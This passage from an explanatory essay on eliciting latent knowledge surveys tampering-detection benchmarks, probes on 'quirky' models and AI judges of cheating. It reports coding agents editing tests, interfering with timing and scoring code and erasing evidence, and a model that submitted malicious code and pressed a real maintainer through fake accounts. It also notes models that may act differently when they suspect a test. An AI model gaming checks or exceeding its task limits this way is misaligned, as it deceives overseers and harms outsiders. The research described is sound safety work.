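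One critic made the objection more exact by considering a new case where two meanings of the question give different answers, though both fit the easy labels. A reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" then has to say "no", whichever meaning the owner had in mind. The group replied that this argument would also prove that no program could learn to tell cats from dogs, since the labels on the pictures always fit other questions too. People also learn each other's concepts from a handful of examples. But a program that sorts pictures is allowed mistakes, so it can rely on the likelier meaning. The rule against ever wrongly saying "yes" doesn't allow that, and the group says elsewhere that the problem is hard because the reporter must follow this rule and also go beyond the easy set.

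With a weaker guarantee, small errors accumulate. A commenter imagined 20 switches, which allow about a million plans, half of them safe. Each round adds one plan and has a one in 1,024 chance of a mistake. Covering the safe plans takes more than 500,000 rounds, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is less than one in 10²²². With 500 switches, the process would need more rounds than the number of operations the whole universe could have performed since the Big Bang. The group granted that this might take unreasonably long, but thought it strange enough that the process was possible in principle.

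Another way to keep errors low is to accept a plan only if several reporters agree. If reporters that rely on cameras, laser measurements and microphones each wrongly accept one theft in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three would wrongly accept only one theft in a million. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the sensors all watch the same vault and are subject to the same physics. Combining the reporters is no better than using a single one against a thief who can fool all three.

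One suggestion from the discussion was to let confidence fall with distance from the original labels. Suppose that each round's conclusions are 99% reliable if the previous round's were right. The chance that the whole chain is right is about 95% after 5 rounds and just under half after 69. An owner who insisted on 95% would stop after the fifth round, without consulting anyone's values. But this works only if the 99% figure is accurate, and the vault example gives a reason to doubt that it would be. A human simulator is right about all of the easy plans, so a developer who checked its record would estimate its reliability at close to 100%, and the simulator would then accept the first well-disguised theft.

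### Honest answers that are false

The group's rule against wrongly saying "yes" is stricter than anything ELK requires. ELK requires only that the reporter not give answers the model clearly knows to be worse than some alternative. If a robber fools the predictor too, the direct translator's "yes" is false but not dishonest.

The examples in *Is ELK enough?* show how much the two standards can differ. When an AI has permanently faked the sensor data and the predictor has stopped tracking the real diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is in the vault, whether or not it is. Yet the question is unambiguous, and the plan contains all the information needed to work out where the diamond is.

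An ideal direct translator is therefore not always conservative in the group's sense. If developers added its answers to their labelled data, one false "yes" of this kind could mislead every later reporter. So repeated extension cannot safely start with a reporter that is only honest, and a solution to ELK would not have the absurd consequences the group describes. Their argument gives reason to doubt only that a "yes" is guaranteed to be true, which Christiano and colleagues never promise.

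An owner who relies on clear answers for his safety would still want such a guarantee. *Is ELK enough?* grants that for each of its example tricks, faking sensor data and building a new AI, there seems to be a question that would expose it. The worry is that nobody knows whether the list of such questions is complete, and the post leaves readers to find the next one.

A question about causes might replace much of the list. In the two examples, the predictor can take its shortcut only because it has worked out that the footage will look normal whatever happens to the real diamond, so the owner could ask whether the footage would still look normal if the diamond were gone. The answer is "yes" for a thief who hangs up a photograph, for the false sensor data and for the newly built AI, and "no" for an ordinary vault with a working camera. The question has borderline cases too, such as the camera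 that fills in detail, and the predictor has to know the answer. If the reporter says that the predictor doesn't know, the owner can treat that as a reason to refuse.

One commenter asked why an AI that builds a cleverer successor would not apply the same safety techniques to it. If the successor also had an honest reporter, the owner could ask that reporter his question, and the older predictor's ignorance would matter less. Another commenter described a design in which people question the reporter about each proposed action and use its answers to train the part of the system that chooses actions. They could then reward plans whose likely consequences they approved of, instead of waiting for a plan to get past their checks. Both ideas require a working reporter for every AI involved, including those that people did not build.

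### Whether this excuses the human simulator

If the group is right that no automatic method can safely extend people's concepts from a limited set of easy cases, then any training method the builder proposes could produce a reporter that wrongly answers "yes". This would make premise 5, that training may produce the human simulator, easier to defend. The other premises would not change, because an owner whose diamond is quickly swapped needs no new concept to understand that it is gone.

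A critic also couldn't use the group's argument to show that the simulator's answers aren't really wrong. The group defines a safe reporter as one that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", which makes sense only if some answers are clearly false. The group also thinks people could come to understand what a model represents by studying it piece by piece, so it doesn't claim that the facts about the diamond can't be learned.

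The group's doubts bear on the hope that clear answers are enough for safety. To keep to clear cases, an AI has to recognise them, which seems to require some knowledge of what people care about, though perhaps not much. The AI can avoid borderline territory without knowing exactly where it begins, just as a walker can stay well back from a cliff without knowing exactly where the edge is. It can treat many clear cases as doubtful, as long as enough good plans remain. But an AI that searches hard for easy plans will find any gaps its caution leaves, and subtle manipulation can change people without creating a doubtful case.

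Caution can also put an AI's owner at a disadvantage, because a rival whose AI accepts plans with doubtful results has more plans to choose from. Christiano and colleagues hope that keeping people safe takes few enough resources for a careful AI to keep up. For changes that might slowly damage people's judgement, they suggest isolating people from some of the changes, or making agreements with other AIs to introduce them slowly. They regard this as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than a problem with alignment in particular.

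## What experiments show about clear and disputed tampering

Researchers have built small simulated vaults in code and have caught AI agents cheating on real programming tasks. To score a tampering detector, they need a record of what really happened, which the SmartVault's owner lacks. Borderline cases make that record hard to write. An experimenter can define tampering so that no case is borderline, leave the borderline cases out, or have a person or another model judge them, and this choice affects what the scores mean.

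### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing tampering detectors. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and the true outcome, which the detector doesn't see in training. Tampering means the same as in the SmartVault, except that the AI has to falsify several measurements.

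In the trusted examples, every measurement matches the truth, as in the SmartVault's easy plans. In the untrusted ones, some measurements don't, and the detector has no information about which. It has to separate real successes, where the measurements and the outcome are both good, from fakes, where only the measurements are good. Its score, called AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A human simulator that used only the measurements would also score 0.5, because the measurements look equally good in both groups.

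One set consists of short Python programs. Each starts with a vault, a list containing an object called Diamond. Then a protector's code and a robber's code run, and three measurements follow: the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake, the robber leaves a rock as hard as the diamond, and the other two readings have already been falsified.

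The diamond counts as safe if the list contains a Diamond object at the end. Anyone can run the program and get a definite answer. A robber cannot take half of the object. If he replaced it with another Diamond object, the diamond would still count as safe, so the definition also settles the kind of question that the ship of Theseus leaves open.

Whether someone has tampered is less clear-cut. Suppose the diamond is in the vault and all three readings are good, but one would have been good even without the diamond, as when a camera plays a recording. A detector of missing diamonds should pass this case, while a detector of tampering should flag it. Roger and colleagues note that either detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper, and they left such cases out of the examples they used for scoring. These cases made up half of all the programs they generated, so the scored examples were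 much less ambiguous than the full set.

The detectors were mostly small classifiers that read the internal state of a model trained to predict the measurements. One learned from examples in which the measurements contradicted each other, a sign that somebody had tampered without fooling every sensor. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. Roger and colleagues conclude that the best results almost match those of a classifier trained on the true answers, but they write elsewhere that the techniques do not come close to it. Either way, the detectors found many fakes without any labelled examples.

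### Truth by another model's verdict

Two of the other sets have no program to run. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must make a certain profit by a deadline. Some of the fictional AIs plan to deceive their auditor instead. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions, and judged whether the money would really be there. The stories describe the plan but not its execution. The judgement is easy if the AI has openly given up on earning the money, but if its plan is honest and risky, the text may not settle whether it works, and the "truth" is GPT-4's guess.

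In the other set, the question is whether a text meets a condition such as "joy", "complex language" or "a niche topic". Meeting the condition triggers certain edits, but other conditions can trigger similar edits, so the edited text may look as if the condition held when it didn't. GPT-4 again supplied the ground truth, and it labeled every text "yes" or "no" even though "joy" is at least as vague as "happy".

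The functions in the last set pass some or all of their five to ten tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first one instead, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Reference solutions determine which functions are correct. GPT-4 wrote these solutions for the easier problems, with an error rate of less than 5%.

| Examples | What fixes the truth | Score for predicting single measurements | Success at spotting fakes |
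|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Running the code | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Stories | GPT-4's verdict | 0.92 | Three beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling |
| Conditions on texts | GPT-4's verdict | 0.84 | Two beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling |
| Functions | Reference solutions | 0.77 | None beat the baselines |

The models did worst on the functions, although a function is usually either correct or not. If vague questions were the main obstacle, the conditions on texts should have produced the worst results. The third column suggests why the functions were harder. The models predicted test results poorly, and even a classifier trained on the true answers had trouble telling which functions were wrong. The difficulty lay in premise 4 of the argument against the excuse, that the predictor represents the difference, rather than in the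 clarity of the question.

But the comparison has limits. Some of the techniques rely on failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, and neither the functions nor the conditions on texts include any. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the techniques failed in those two cases for realistic reasons or because the examples were unrealistic. They also used fixed examples, so no AI was searching for plans that a detector would miss.

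### Right answers for Alice, wrong ones for Bob

Another design ensures that the model has the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In addition questions, for instance, a model had to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt named Bob. They trained eight models on each of 12 subjects, for a total of 96.

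Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal states, using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On average, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. It recovered about 0.26 of the 0.34 gap between the other two, which they calculate as 75% from unrounded figures. When the test questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

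Probes in the middle layers tended to track the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Two methods that need almost no labels each recovered 54% of the gap with Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% with every question, including Bob's.

An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions scored up to 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Such detectors were less dependable in later experiments by Johnston and colleagues with similar models.

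The "hard" questions in this experiment are difficult but not borderline. A sum is hard if its smaller number is large, and a question about a city is hard if the city is small. The vaguest subject is probably whether a review is positive or negative, since a review can be mixed. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on reviews, but every review had one of the two labels, so this result doesn't show how the probe handled a review that fit neither label.

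For ELK, the bigger limitation is that people know all the answers. A probe that had learned "what a well-informed person would say" would score as well as one that had learned "what is true". Bob's mistakes also come from a simple rule that the experimenters invented, not from deception or missing information. So the experiment shows that a model's state can contain a correct answer that its output contradicts, and that a probe can find it. It doesn't show that training would produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

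### Agents that cheat on programming tasks

More recent experiments study cheating that nobody planted. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described many examples in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025). In some, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program faster but interfered with the timing or scoring code. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such solution followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

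That answer makes it hard to excuse the cheating by saying that the user's wishes were unclear. But o3 was asked afterwards, so its answer shows that it could recognise the cheating but not whether it did so while working.

Models have continued to cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The technology news site Futurism reported that, in further METR tests, an Anthropic agent exploited loopholes although its programmer had told it not to cheat, and an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software and inserted code to erase the evidence. Explicit instructions like these remove much of the doubt about what counts as a violation.

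Most counts of cheating mix clear cases with disputed ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports them separately. Coding agents received 154 difficult programming problems, along with test files they could read and edit. In nine of the problems, which Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous, the tests accept only one of several valid outputs or contradict the problem description. Some of these nine are practically impossible to pass without copying the expected outputs or changing the tests.

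They count both of these as reward hacking, though simply deleting the test files after passing doesn't qualify. They put "heuristic solutions" in a separate grey area. Such a program might work through small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. In the table, cheating means reward hacking in the strict sense:

| Agent | Cheating on 145 unambiguous problems | Cheating on 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic solutions to unambiguous problems |
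|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The three agents cheated 14 times in 462 attempts, or 3%. Nine of the 14 cases come from the ambiguous problems, which account for only 27 attempts. Without those problems, the rate falls to 1.1%, but bad tests don't explain the remaining five cases, in which the agent cheated despite having a fair test. The numbers are small, especially for the nine ambiguous problems, so they are weak evidence about which agent is worst.

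How broadly one defines cheating matters even more than which problems one includes. GPT-5, acting as the judge, classified 4.5% of Sonnet 4's attempts as cheating in the strict sense, and 25.3% of the same attempts when heuristic solutions also counted. Sonnet 4 sometimes cheats under either definition, but how it compares with another agent might depend on which definition is used.

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, is also designed to remove the doubt. Its tests contradict the problem description, so any program that passes them must have broken the rules. Gabor and colleagues object that many violations consisted of correcting a wrong test. The instructions forbade this, but a user might well welcome it. The experiment has an exact criterion for breaking the rules, but people can still dispute whether a particular violation was bad.

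The models also cheated less often on the programming contest problems in *ImpossibleBench* than on the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*. GPT-5 cheated in roughly 0% of attempts compared with 44%, and Sonnet 4 in about 5% compared with 33%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to copy an expected answer when it is valid than when it is wrong.

An agent can cheat and still produce a correct program. Gabor and colleagues hid some tests from the agents, expecting that a cheating program would pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Of the 14 programs that did so, seven were cheating, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gemini once edited the testing script but submitted a correct program, which passed every test. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, partly because the edit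 removed the time limit. It resembles the recording that plays while the diamond is still in place, because the outcome is fine but the test would not have revealed a bad one.

### How often the judges agree

Automatic checks and AI judges flagged suspicious programs, and a human reviewer made the final decision. Gabor and colleagues then compared several AI judges with these decisions on the programs by Codex and Claude Code, 290 for unambiguous problems and 18 for ambiguous ones. An error in this table is a decision that differs from the reviewer's:

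| AI judge | Errors on 290 programs for unambiguous problems | Errors on 18 programs for ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 4 |

Stronger judges made almost no errors on the unambiguous problems but did no better than weak ones on the ambiguous problems. GPT-5 agreed with the reviewer on 99.7% of the unambiguous problems and 78% of the ambiguous ones. The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the reviewer and the judge had each picked seven of the 18 programs at random, they would have agreed on nine or ten of them on average, a little over half.

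Gabor and colleagues think there is a reasonable argument for nearly all of GPT-5's decisions on the ambiguous problems. For example, two programs calculated the correct number, then printed it with the number of decimal places each test demanded, which varied arbitrarily. GPT-5 flagged this as cheating, but the reviewer did not. GPT-5's errors in such cases are better evidence that the cases are borderline than that GPT-5 is a bad judge.

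Each flagged program needed only one reviewer's decision, so the comparison doesn't measure how often two people would agree, and the count of clear cheating depends on individual judgement. Finding out how much of that count is disputable requires several people to review the same programs independently. Their agreement wouldn't prove them right, since the labels for the blog posts were unanimous but often mistaken.

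Reporting clear and ambiguous cases separately also makes an AI judge's miss rate easier to interpret. In both *EvilGenie* and METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the judge missed 16.7% of the cheating that people had confirmed. In *EvilGenie*, every program that GPT-5 missed belonged to an ambiguous problem. METR's figure isn't divided this way, so it doesn't show whether its judge missed any blatant cheating. METR's judge also worked on more complex tasks and raised more false alarms, 4.6% compared with about 1% in *EvilGenie*.

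### An attack the model judged harmful when asked

An AI that can tell right from wrong in a clear case may still act wrongly. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, to approve it.

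Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of its progress, and the researchers added facts to this summary that pointed to the maintainer being a real outsider. Starting from the same edited summary, in some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

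With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models clearly showed the gap.

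This study tests how an AI acts, not whether it reports honestly on what its sensors don't show. Mythos 5 often gave the correct answer when asked, whereas a human simulator would give the wrong one. The study still bears on ambiguity as an excuse, because the model produced much of the ambiguity itself. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although real developers who use such assistants also have these files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable.

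They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task. But a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect anything it considered while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. By the standards for attributing knowledge discussed earlier, it is uncertain whether a model that never considered the harm "knew" about it at the time.

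The recreated situations also make it hard to define a true answer. The original maintainer was real, but nobody was at risk in the simulation, so a model that suspected a simulation would have been right. The researchers could judge answers only by the evidence they had put in the summary. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often.

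Järviniemi and colleagues included the model in a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios. It concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5 and between 0% and 8% for the six other models. Newer Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't say whether these models are better aligned or just better at recognising a test.

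### Only what people can label

Mallen and colleagues explain that they chose difficult questions people can answer because, in fields where experts really struggle, there would be no ground truth for measuring progress. All the studies in this section share this constraint. The researchers already knew the truth or had a way of deciding it, so every case fits human concepts well enough for somebody to label it.

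The models also learned from human writing and code. Tracking whether an object is in a list helps a model predict Python code, and the model represents that fact in terms close to the programmer's own, so a probe needs only a short dictionary to translate it. Success there is weak evidence that probes would work on a predictor that tracks the world through concepts no person has, because the dictionary might be enormous.

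Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. If no probe can identify which functions are wrong, the model may not represent the difference, or it may represent it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Even a probe trained on the true answers can't distinguish these explanations, since it can find only what a probe of its kind can express.

Studies of cheating agents use far more capable models, but their counts include only cheating that someone recognises. Gabor and colleagues checked a sample of the programs that nobody had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. That seems reasonable for short programs, but it makes their count a minimum. Such a count would miss the tampering that ELK is about, because neither the reviewer nor any automatic check would notice it.

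An artificial world with exact rules could relax the constraint a little. In the Game of Life, experimenters can record every cell, so they would know whether a glider had passed even if the model represented the world very differently from the way they do. ARC's proposed test with two sensors has this advantage. The experimenters would still have to choose a pattern they could define, and the model would have to develop strange concepts of its own, which a model trained on human text may never do.
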